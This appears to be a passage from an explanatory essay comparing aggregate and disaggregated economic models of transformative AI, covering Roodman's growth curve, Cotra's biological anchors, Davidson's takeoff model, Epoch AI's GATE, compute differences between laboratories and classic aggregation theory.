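# Aggregate and disaggregated models of transformative AI, and differences between laboratories, countries and users

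## What does it mean to model the world as one actor?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers who try to forecast it usually build a quantitative model. Its equations describe how spending on computer chips and research makes AI more capable, and how more capable AI changes what the economy produces. The researchers then run the equations forward to get a date or a growth rate.

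Modellers have to decide early on how many actors a model will contain. An aggregate model describes the world, or the whole AI industry, by totals or averages. A disaggregated model has separate variables for laboratories, countries, sectors or firms, and rules for how they affect one another. Modellers faced this choice long before modern AI. World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, treated the planet as a single region.

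### The basic terms

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) gave a rough definition much like the one above, then added a longer one because the first left so much to judgement. Under the longer definition, AI can qualify in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or earned more than half of the world's wages. Or it could itself be the driving technology, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons. So a system that read the literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might count even if it could do little else. *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative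 AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reports that most people who meet the definition misunderstand it, apparently because they miss this breadth or something like it.

Some forecasters define transformative AI by its effect on economic growth. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's definition, which is software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever doing so would be profitable. An economy that grew by 3% a year would then grow by 30%. Because the definition assumes this widespread use, it excludes the adoption lag (the time between a technology's first use somewhere and its use by a given firm or country). AI could therefore meet this definition in a year when measured growth had not changed.

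That definition uses gross world product, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) puts it at about $100 trillion, roughly half of which pays for human labour. AI that automated a fifth of that labour would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

On the technical side the usual yardstick is effective compute. Compute is the quantity of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system, which engineers count in FLOP, or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Better algorithms get more out of each step, and Davidson allows for this with a simple product:

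effective compute = software × physical compute

In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 software may do as much as ten with 2020 software, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2025 would count as 10^26 FLOP in 2020 terms. Davidson treats every algorithmic advance as a multiplier like this. That is already a kind of aggregation, because the same number covers both tricks that let an old task run on less compute and ideas that make a new task possible.

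In economics, a representative agent is one imagined household or firm whose choices stand for everyone's. If half of a population saves a tenth of its income, the other half saves three tenths, and both halves earn the same, a modeller can replace them all with one household that saves a fifth. A social planner is one imagined decision-maker who allocates all resources to maximise a stated measure of welfare. Given the world's output for the year, the planner decides how to divide it between consumption, chip factories and research. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a planner with a representative household, but a model can use either one without the other. For example, it can place a representative household in an economy of competing firms, or have a planner weigh the interests of households that differ.

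### Three ways of being aggregate

People use the word "aggregate" for models with any of three properties, and a model can have one without the others. Its output may be a single figure for the world, such as gross world product in 2040. Its inputs may be world totals, such as all AI chips or all research spending. Or a single agent may make all the decisions in the model.

The economist David Roodman's projection of gross world product is about as aggregate as a model can be in how it treats outputs and inputs. It extrapolates from past world output, and according to Kokotajlo, the median projection reaches infinity in 2047. It doesn't model anyone's decisions, so it neither has nor needs a planner.

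Davidson's model is more mixed. He asks how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) and AI that could automate all of them. Those tasks are counted across the whole world, and the model's inputs include world spending on research and chips. But AI capability in the model depends on the size of the largest single training run, which belongs to the leading developer. Spending also follows growth paths that Davidson assumes, rather than the best path as chosen by a planner. GATE is aggregate in all three respects, although its single planner still faces tasks that vary in how hard they are to automate.

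The number of decision-makers in a model is separate from whether it reports world totals. A modeller could give twenty governments their own chip stocks and policies, let them react to each other, and add up their output at the end. This model would produce a single figure for gross world product but would otherwise be thoroughly disaggregated. A model of how one leading laboratory automates its own research would have one decision-maker and might contain no world totals. Calling both models "aggregate" would not tell a reader how many actors each one has or whether it covers the whole world.

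### Which differences are at issue

Laboratories differ most measurably in computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of five leading developers in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about 0.6 million. The gap is nearly threefold, even though outsiders tend to group these developers together as "the frontier labs".

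Countries also differ in how much AI compute their companies own. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures describe who owns the chips, not where they are located. Still, a model that gave each country a share of compute in proportion to its population or economic output would start with a very inaccurate distribution.

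The firms that use AI also differ, as do the tasks they might use it for. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) contrasts copywriters, who make up about 0.17% of the American workforce, with health care workers, who make up about 13% of employment. A program that writes fluent marketing copy does a large part of a copywriter's job and very little of a nurse's. Even where AI can do the task, as in reading medical images, a hospital has to deal with device regulation, malpractice liability and insurers' reimbursement codes before it can rely on the program, while an advertising agency can start using AI almost immediately.

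### Totals, averages and the leader

A world total adds up all actors, an average divides that total by the number of actors, and a leader's value is that of the single most advanced actor. These three values can differ widely, as the compute estimates show. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's operating stock at the end of 2025 at about 16 million H100-equivalents, assuming chips start operating one quarter after they are sold. With a two-quarter lag, the stock would be about 12 million. The other rows below come from adding and dividing the median estimates for the five laboratories.

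| Computing power at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| World total in operation | about 16 million |
| Five laboratories together | about 6.1 million |
| Leader (OpenAI) | about 1.7 million |
| Average of the five | about 1.2 million |

Suppose a forecaster concludes that some capability will appear once one laboratory commands 16 million H100-equivalents. Comparing that threshold with the world total would wrongly suggest that it has already been met. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace OpenAI would need roughly another 1.6 years to reach it. The average across developers is even less reliable than the total, because it depends on which developers one counts. Adding a hundred small developers to the list would sharply lower the average without changing the leader's value.

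Growth rates also differ between series. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. A hundredfold increase takes 4.2 years at threefold annual growth and 3.3 years at fourfold growth, so the choice of series shifts a forecast by most of a year even if the assumptions about AI stay the same.

However, the leader cannot outgrow the world total forever, because its share of that total cannot exceed one. In Epoch AI's illustration, two laboratories together start with a fifth of the world's compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the chip industry does.

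Davidson builds this limit into his model by setting spending on the largest training run roughly equal to world spending on compute times the fraction that goes to training. In his simplest calculation, which leaves out AI's help with research, effective compute in the largest run grows about fivefold a year at first, then about two and a half times a year once the fraction can't rise any further. A ten-thousandfold increase takes about eight years on that path, compared with a little under six if the leader's early trend had continued.

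The modeler also has to specify what the leader leads in. OpenAI probably used the most compute in 2025, but it owns very little of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* (2026) estimates that Google, the largest owner, holds about a quarter of the world total and rents much of it out. A laboratory's largest training run uses only part of its compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, and that in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Using a laboratory's total compute as the size of its largest training run would therefore overestimate that run.

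A total also depends on the weights chosen for adding up unlike things. A report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives two of Epoch AI's growth figures for the same stock of chips between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The stock grew 2.6 times when measured by peak arithmetic speed at 8-bit precision, and 4.6 times when measured by how many requests from AI agents the chips could serve at once. The figures differ because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which have more and faster memory, make up about half of the stock on the arithmetic measure and 73% on the agent measure. Both figures are valid, so a forecaster who puts "growth in world compute" into a model has to choose between them.

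The same confusion affects economic output. AI Frontiers compares published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth, which run from 0.1% to 30%, by applying them all to United States GDP. But Epoch AI's forecast is for gross world product, McKinsey's is for productivity in 47 countries, and another starts from advanced economies. If AI sped up growth in the United States first, a world growth rate would understate American growth in those years. In the comments on his essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo agrees that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, because growth would probably accelerate there first.

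### What the two sides disagree about

Kokotajlo wants to forecast the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks that even the better measure of output is a poor guide to it. World output and the point of no return both lag behind AI capabilities, but he sees no reason why the two lags should match. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI to themselves and sell none of it, leaving growth unchanged. Or a government might requisition the country's big computing centres and build a human-level system that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. This system would be far too expensive to transform the economy, but it might still be clever enough to neutralise its opponents.

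Kokotajlo also cites a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850. In all of these cases the outcome depends on who holds a capability, which a world total cannot show. Kokotajlo claims only that the point of no return might reasonably come first. His scenarios show that power can shift without a matching change in output, but they don't help much with estimating how likely that is.

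*GATE* concedes that real laboratories compete, and that modelling a single planner who coordinates all investment may give the wrong pace of progress. It uses a planner anyway, to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures". This is a serious reason, because a modeller who includes competitors has to specify how they compete, and nobody knows whether the AI industry of 2035 will be a monopoly, a price war or a set of state programmes.

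*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, takes the preference for simplicity further. It offers a model with 8 parameters as a more understandable and robust alternative to the AI Futures Model, which has 33. In a discussion of the note on the forum LessWrong, one example showed that a single extra parameter in the larger model, which governs whether AI progress on long tasks keeps speeding up, could move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2049. But one participant found the simple model's confidence in 99% automation before 2040 implausibly high. Leaving out a source of uncertainty narrows the forecast without adding any information about when automation will arrive.

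METR's comparison is only an analogy for modelling actors separately, since the troublesome parameter describes AI progress in general rather than a difference between laboratories. Separate actors may make the problem worse because they add parameters. If each of five laboratories has its own copy of 8 parameters, the model has 40, plus another 10 if it uses one parameter for the influence between each pair of laboratories. A sensible modeller would use the same values across laboratories for most parameters and vary only those supported by data.

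Whether a single-actor model is enough depends on the question. A roughly correct total may be enough to estimate the growth rate of the world economy. But predicting whether one company or government will gain a decisive lead requires knowing the differences between them, which even an accurate total doesn't show. The best public estimates of those differences are still imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which is too wide to determine whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more.

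## How do aggregate models arrive at a date or a growth rate?

Four models cover most of the ways forecasters have turned totals into predictions. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a curve to the history of world output. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimates how much computation transformative AI would need and when somebody could afford it. In Davidson's 2023 model, AI speeds up the research that improves AI. GATE (2025) adds a decision-maker who chooses how much to invest.

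| Model | World totals | Leader's values | Who decides on investment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Gross world product | None | Nobody | Median path reaches infinity in 2047 |
| Cotra | None (everyone faces the same chip prices and algorithms) | Largest training run | Nobody; Cotra assumes a path | Even odds of transformative AI by about 2050 |
| Davidson | Output, spending on chips and research | Largest training run | Nobody; Davidson assumes growth rates | Even odds that AI goes from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks within three years |
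| GATE | Output, capital, labour, effective compute | Largest training run | One planner | Growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average during automation |

### Roodman's curve

Roodman's main series of gross world product starts in 10,000 BCE. Leaving out random shocks and a small constant term, the curve he fitted to it is

growth rate of output = s × (output)^B

where s sets the scale and B is how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B were zero, the economy would grow at the same rate at every size, which is ordinary exponential growth. Roodman's estimate was about 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. Each doubling then takes only about two thirds as long as the one before it, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. On this simplified formula, the wait until output becomes infinite is 1 / (B × current growth rate).

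At 3% growth, the wait from 2019 would be about 61 years, until 2080. Roodman's median was 2047 because his fitted curve implies that an economy the size of the world's in 2019 should grow at roughly 6.5% a year. Actual growth had been below the curve for decades, as Roodman pointed out, and it has stayed near 3% since then, apart from the slump of 2020 and the rebound of 2021.

Roodman read the infinity as a sign that the economy's long-run path is unstable and that steady growth can't be assumed, not as a literal prediction. Because the model doesn't include AI, it can't be used to work out how a chip shortage or a research breakthrough would affect the date.

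### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's model does contain a mechanism. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year in which

spending on the largest run × computation per dollar × algorithmic progress since 2020 ≥ computation required with 2020 algorithms

Nobody knows how much computation is needed to train a transformative model, so Cotra gave that quantity a probability distribution based on comparisons with biology. The lowest anchor is the computation a human brain performs in its first thirty years, which she put at about 10^24 FLOP. The highest is the computation all animal brains performed over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. Most of the anchors in between extrapolate how much training a neural network of roughly brain-like size would need. Cotra weighted and combined the anchors, then calculated for each year the probability that enough computation would be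 available. The median date was about 2050.

Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, that better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, and that from 2025 on, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Together these multiply the left-hand side by about 2.5 each year, so a ten-thousandfold increase takes about ten years.

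The inputs have grown much faster than that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects later estimates in which the computation used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year, and algorithmic progress has cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, these increase effective computation by a factor of 12 to 15 a year. In 2022, Cotra brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward to about 2040.

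Faster growth in inputs brings the date forward only if the estimated compute requirement was about right, and there is little evidence on that. *GATE* puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is fifty times Cotra's figure for a human upbringing. No economic transformation followed. That is evidence against the lowest anchor in its raw form (Cotra had given it only about 5% of the weight), but it is almost no evidence about the higher ones.

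### Davidson's feedback from AI to research

In Cotra's model the inputs grow at the same speed whatever AI can do. Davidson dropped that assumption. In his model, AI that can do part of the work of chip designers and programmers adds to the research effort, so hardware and software improve faster as AI improves. Effective compute in the largest run grows at the sum of four rates:

growth in the largest run = growth in world spending on compute + growth in the share of it that goes to the largest run + hardware progress + software progress

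Turning this sum into a forecast requires two more numbers. The first is the effective compute needed to automate every cognitive task, for which Davidson's median was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The second, which he calls the FLOP gap, is the ratio of that amount to the amount needed to automate 20% of the tasks. His central value was about ten thousand. With AI's help in research, his median time to cross the gap was about three years, compared with about eight in the simple calculation described earlier. He gave roughly a 25% chance that crossing it would take less than one year and a 20% chance that it would take more than ten.

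How much AI's help speeds up progress depends on the returns to research. Davidson estimated from data on graphics chips between 2006 and 2022 that hardware efficiency doubled about five times each time research input doubled. With returns that high, even a modest addition to the research workforce matters a good deal. If the returns are falling as chips approach physical limits, the crossing would take longer.

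Nobody can yet score the three-year median, because there is no agreed measure of when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. Workers' reports of productivity gains from AI provide some evidence on the mechanism. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff reported gains of about 4 times. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite both figures, think Anthropic's is very likely an overestimate.

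### GATE's three modules

Davidson's model assumes that spending grows faster once AI is visibly valuable. But investors who expect AI to automate most work have a reason to spend more before then, and that spending brings automation closer. GATE calculates investment instead of assuming it. Its three modules turn money into effective compute, effective compute into automated tasks, and automated tasks into output. Part of the output then goes back into the first module as investment.

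In the AI development module, money can buy chips, hardware research or software research. Both kinds of research follow the same rule:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × (efficiency)^−φ × (research spending)^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace. A positive φ means gains get harder to find as efficiency rises, and a λ below one means extra money has diminishing effects. With λ at its default of 0.14, doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10%. Progress also slows as hardware and software approach their assumed limits.

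The module then keeps track of the world's stock of effective compute:

yearly change in effective compute = software growth × existing stock − depreciation + new chips at current hardware and software efficiency

The formula treats hardware and software differently because a better algorithm makes every installed chip more useful, whereas a better chip design only helps those who buy new chips. About 30% of installed chips wear out each year. Expanding the stock quickly costs disproportionately more, because chip factories take around two years to build and depend on specialised suppliers.

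The automation module divides the stock of compute between training AI and running it. Training adds to the largest training run, and the size of that run determines which tasks AI can do. Below a lower threshold, the share of tasks AI can do stays at its starting value. Between the lower threshold and an upper one, each tenfold increase in the run's compute adds the same number of percentage points to that share. Above the upper threshold, AI can do every task. If AI could do 10% of tasks at the start and the upper threshold were ten thousand times the lower one, each tenfold increase would add 22.5 points.

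The largest training run nominally describes the leading laboratory, but GATE assigns it all of the world's training compute because a single planner has no reason to fund rival runs. If five laboratories split that compute equally, the largest run would be a fifth of the size, which would lower the automated share in the example above by about 16 percentage points.

Using more computation to run a system can partly make up for less training. In an example from *GATE*, using a hundred times more computation per task lets a system trained with 10^30 FLOP do what would otherwise require training with 10^31 FLOP. This substitution has limits, so hard enough tasks require a larger training run. The compute left over for running AI supplies "digital workers". The number of digital workers in each task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one human worker.

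The macroeconomic module combines human and digital workers with capital. With the default settings, it amounts to

output = constant × (combined labour across all tasks)^0.65 × (capital)^0.35

Digital workers are perfect substitutes for human workers in automated tasks, but labour is complementary across tasks, so plenty of labour in one task cannot make up for a shortage in another. A single parameter, ρ, sets how strongly a shortage in some tasks holds back the rest.

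Its default value of −0.65 happens to give a simple rule. If AI supplies unlimited labour in some share of tasks, displaced people do not move to other work, and capital stays fixed, output is multiplied by 1 / (1 − automated share). Automating half of all tasks then doubles output, and automating 90% raises it tenfold. If displaced people do move to the remaining tasks, which is GATE's default, automating half slightly more than triples output. Either way, most of the gain comes when only a few tasks still depend on people, which is why growth in GATE accelerates most at high levels of automation.

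### What the planner chooses

Each year the planner divides output between consumption and four kinds of investment (chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital), and also divides compute between training and running AI. The aim is to maximise the representative household's satisfaction from consumption over time:

total welfare = sum over all years of (discount factor × utility of consumption per person)

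The default discount rate is 5% a year. Utility rises with consumption, but each extra dollar adds less, so the planner prefers steady consumption to very low consumption followed by very high consumption. Building a chip factory reduces consumption now, and the benefit comes later, when the extra compute automates more tasks.

The equations cannot be solved with a formula, so a computer searches for a solution. It has to choose five numbers for each of 160 simulated years, or 800 in all. The program starts from a guess and keeps adjusting the numbers in whichever direction raises welfare, until further adjustment makes little difference. Because the numbers for all years are chosen together, the planner in effect knows the whole future in advance, including that full automation is possible and how much compute it will take.

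In the default run, such a planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* calls this unrealistic and attributes it to the assumption that AI can replace people in every task without extra equipment such as robots. More generally, according to the announcement, investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times its level when the announcement was published. In the model, growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the historical 3%, or 6% to 60% a year. Even under conservative settings, the world has enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

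Actual spending in 2026 is far below the planner's 20% of world output. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77% on 2025, according to a count published by Tom's Hardware after first-quarter earnings (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). That is about 0.7% of world output, using GATE's starting figure of $110 trillion. The count leaves out Chinese companies and the laboratories' own research budgets, and it includes some buildings and equipment that have little to do with AI. Even if the true total were twice as large, the planner's 20% would be about fifteen times as high.

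The direction fits better than the level. GATE starts from compute investment of $200 billion a year, a rough figure for 2024, and these four companies alone now plan to spend more than three times that. If their spending kept growing by 77% a year and world output stood still, it would reach 10% of output in just under five years. (That is arithmetic, not a forecast. At some point the companies would run out of willing lenders, electricity or chips.)

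An optional setting removes some of the planner's foresight. The planner then considers several automation curves that look the same up to a point, after which all but one of them flatten before reaching full automation. As training runs grow, the planner learns which curves were wrong. This uncertainty tends to delay investment, and it seems to describe how a company decides whether to order another data centre better than the default does.

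The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin criticized the model's growth figures in a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). They reported that the default run gives 23% growth in world output in 2027, and each put the chance of that at around one in a thousand. Benzell argued that for world output to grow that fast, the average sector must too, and the world economy includes people who mine ore by hand in Africa and millions of low-skilled cleaners in India. A software company could grow by 23% without any of these workers becoming more productive.

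In GATE's documentation, Epoch AI describes these numbers as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecast. It considers the general patterns more reliable than the quantities, so taking a date from GATE goes against Epoch AI's advice. It also warns that the search can fail to find the best plan, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result persists.

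### Why a planner, and what GATE leaves out

Using a planner lets the developers avoid an arbitrary choice of market structure and makes the model easier to compute. *GATE* suggests that the result may also be a reasonable forecast if the key markets turn out to be competitive.

That suggestion has a known weakness, because much of the value of a discovery goes to people other than its discoverer, as when rivals copy an algorithm. A planner counts all of these benefits, while a company counts only its own, so a planner will usually fund more research. GATE has an optional setting that makes the planner undervalue research by a factor the user chooses, but that choice brings back some of the arbitrariness that the planner was meant to avoid.

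GATE's developers list competition between laboratories among the model's omissions. The model cannot represent a company that releases a system early to beat a rival, or one that keeps a system to itself because it has no rivals. It also produces no wages, prices or interest rates. The lack of interest rates matters because they reflect investors' expectations. If investors expected growth of 20% within a few years, interest rates should already reflect it, so a model that produced interest rates could be compared with the market today rather than in 2035.

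Most of GATE's other omissions push its forecast in a recognisable direction. The model leaves out technological progress outside AI, including any advances AI might bring in medicine or materials, so it may understate growth. Leaving out the supply of training data may make automation look too easy. GATE also treats all algorithmic progress as a multiplier on compute, which could shift the dates either way. It does not distinguish manual from mental tasks or allow new kinds of work to appear. In the model, displaced workers either move to other tasks instantly or never work again.

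The economist Ben Golub was much more favourable than the podcasters in a review that Epoch AI published. He recommended publication, possibly in a leading macroeconomics journal, and expected the treatment of hardware and software to become a benchmark for economists. He also praised the attention to bottlenecks, which he thought technology leaders often ignore. His main worry was that GATE fixes the value of ρ. AI that starts by doing routine work for experienced professionals may end up replacing or supervising them, and he thought many of GATE's qualitative results could be fragile if ρ changed over time or differed across the economy.

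Benzell made the related objection that using a single value of ρ assumes every pair of tasks is equally hard to substitute for one another. Trimming hedges would be as hard to substitute for driving buses as washing a customer's hair is for cutting it. Fradkin conceded that macroeconomists make this assumption all the time. But it matters more here than usual because ρ largely determines how much output rises before automation is complete.

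Golub thought the planner was a reasonable starting point but wanted taxes and subsidies added, since policy is one of the model's main uses. He also questioned whether companies do too little AI research. They may overinvest to be first in a market where the winner takes most of the profit, and they do not bear all the harm from accidents or misuse. If so, a planner who cared about those risks would develop AI more slowly than the market. GATE's optional setting covers only the case where companies invest too little.

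### Can AI progress sustain its own acceleration?

More recent aggregate work isolates one part of this machinery. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their base model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The model's condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

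(elasticity of discoveries to existing algorithms) + (elasticity of discoveries to AI capability) × (elasticity of capability to algorithms) > 1

Suppose the left-hand side is 1.2. Algorithms that are 1% better then lead to 1.2% more improvement each year, so the growth rate rises. If the left-hand side is 0.8, the yearly improvement still increases, but only by 0.8%, and growth slows. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the first term alone is well below one, so whether the left-hand side exceeds one depends on how much AI contributes.

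To quantify the condition, the paper rewrites it as a product of three terms that must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this term is about 1. The second is the gain in research productivity for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The third is how fast the index rises with effective compute, estimated at about 6.5. Given these estimates, each point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive to meet the condition.

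The best available estimate is a gain of about 9% a point, compounded. This assumes that Anthropic's staff are right about their fourfold gain, and that all of it arrived over the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 outscores Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. The paper concludes that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though it may be getting closer.

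This is a reasonable reading, but modest changes to the inputs would reverse it. The highest estimate of algorithmic progress that the paper lists is tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would roughly double the return to research and lower the bar from 15% to about 7%. The 9% is also an average. If the whole gain had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17%. Other evidence supports the reading. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes. If so, the return would be lower.

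It is also unclear whose progress the calculation describes. The estimate of staff growth uses data on leading laboratories, the estimate of growth in experimental computing uses the world's stock of AI chips, and the estimate of the productivity gain uses one company's employees. An extended version of the model lets AI raise output, which then pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues point out that output here can mean either GDP or the revenue of a single AI firm. The algebra is the same in both cases, but one firm can buy more chips without much affecting their price, while the price rises if all firms try to do so at once.

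An acceleration might not show up in GDP. The paper separates the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that produce most of the economy's output. AI might become very good at optimising code, where a program can check the result in minutes, but improve only slowly at work whose success takes months to judge. Davidson's model and GATE in effect use a single number for capability, so they would not capture this difference.

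The extended version builds on *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which analyses several technologies that feed one another. Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration can sustain one together. Suppose a 1% rise in the stock of software speeds up software research by 0.6% and chip production by 0.5%, while a 1% rise in the stock of chips speeds up chip production by 0.6% and software research by 0.5%. Neither technology could sustain an acceleration alone. But if both stocks rise by 1%, additions to each rise by 1.1%, which is more than the stocks themselves rose, so growth speeds up.

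In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones considers both explosive growth and a future in which bottlenecks hold AI back. Ruan surveys this literature in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), finds that projected output depends radically on the assumptions, and describes the conditions for explosive growth as demanding.

### Forecasts by judgement

Many well-known dates come from asking people rather than from equations. These forecasts are also aggregate, because the question is usually about a single event happening anywhere in the world. Respondents may have particular laboratories or countries in mind, but the published median does not show which.

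In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that its expert panel's median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 2047. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032 in late July 2026. Some of the gap of almost eighteen years between the experts and Metaculus comes from different definitions of general AI.

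The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including judges, therapists and diplomats as well as programmers. The Metaculus question requires a single system to pass a two-hour conversation test against judges who are trying to catch it out, answer exam questions across many subjects, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The model car makes the Metaculus question harder in one respect, since the institute's definition excludes physical work. Otherwise the Metaculus question is much less demanding, because a system could pass all four tests and still be worse than most professionals at a job such as diplomacy.

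The institute's median of 2050 is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, whereas the Metaculus median is unconditional. The panel gave a median chance of 80% to AGI arriving before 2100, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050, and the year by which they would give even odds is later. Making both medians unconditional therefore widens the gap in years, although the definitions explain part of it.

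Changing the definition can move a date by years even within one group of forecasters. Metaculus also asks about "weakly general AI", which has to pass an easier set of tests and needs no robotics. The median forecast for that was August 2028, four years earlier than for the harder question.

Other judgement forecasts concern a rate or a capability. In a pilot study that METR published in 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Clark's prediction could come true at one laboratory while every other laboratory and nearly all of the world economy carried on as before.

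## When can a total stand in for its parts?

A single imagined household that saves 20% of its income can represent a population in which one half saves 10% and the other saves 30%, but only while both halves earn the same. If the income share of the half that saves more rises to 75%, the population saves 25% of its income (0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10%). The 20% figure is then wrong, even though nobody's saving habits have changed. Aggregate forecasts of AI make the same kind of substitution for laboratories, firms and countries, and economists have studied since the 1950s when it is exact and how it fails.

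### Equal responses or fixed shares

Suppose that each actor has an input x, such as compute, and an output y, such as revenue, and that a straight line connects them:

y_i = a_i + b_i × x_i

The subscript i labels the actor. The actor's response, b_i, is the extra output from one more unit of input. Adding up all the actors gives

total output = (sum of all a_i) + (sum of all b_i × share_i) × total input

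where share_i is the actor's share of the total input. There are two cases in which the total input is enough to work out the total output. If every actor has the same b, it makes no difference who holds the input. If the shares never change, the sum in the second bracket is constant even when the responses differ. The two halves of the population respond differently to income, so one household can represent them only until the shares move.

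The economist W. M. Gorman studied the problem for households in 1953. *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) gives two standard sets of assumptions under which a population acts like one household. In the first, everybody has identical preferences and buys twice as much of everything when their income doubles. In the second, preferences differ, but each person's purchases still rise in proportion to their income, and the distribution of income stays fixed when prices change. Kirman doubts that many economists would find either set plausible.

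Franklin Fisher asked when firms' capital adds up to a single stock. He assumed that doubling all inputs doubles output, that workers can move to whichever firm uses them best, and that capital has to stay where it is. Under these assumptions, he found that a single stock exists only if the firms' technologies are identical apart from a multiplier on capital, as when one machine in the first firm does the work of two in the second. Effective compute, with its software multiplier, has this form. Two laboratories' compute could be added into one total if their algorithms differed only in how much they got out of each FLOP, but not if one laboratory's algorithms could do something that the other's couldn't do at any scale. In *Aggregation in Production Functions*, a survey for economists who use aggregate production functions, Felipe and Fisher (2003) describe the aggregation problems as "insurmountable".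 Most growth models still have an aggregate production function at their core, and so does GATE.

Henri Theil worked out in 1954 what happens when a statistician estimates a relation from totals anyway. With one input, the estimate is a weighted average of the actors' responses:

estimated response = sum of all b_i × w_i

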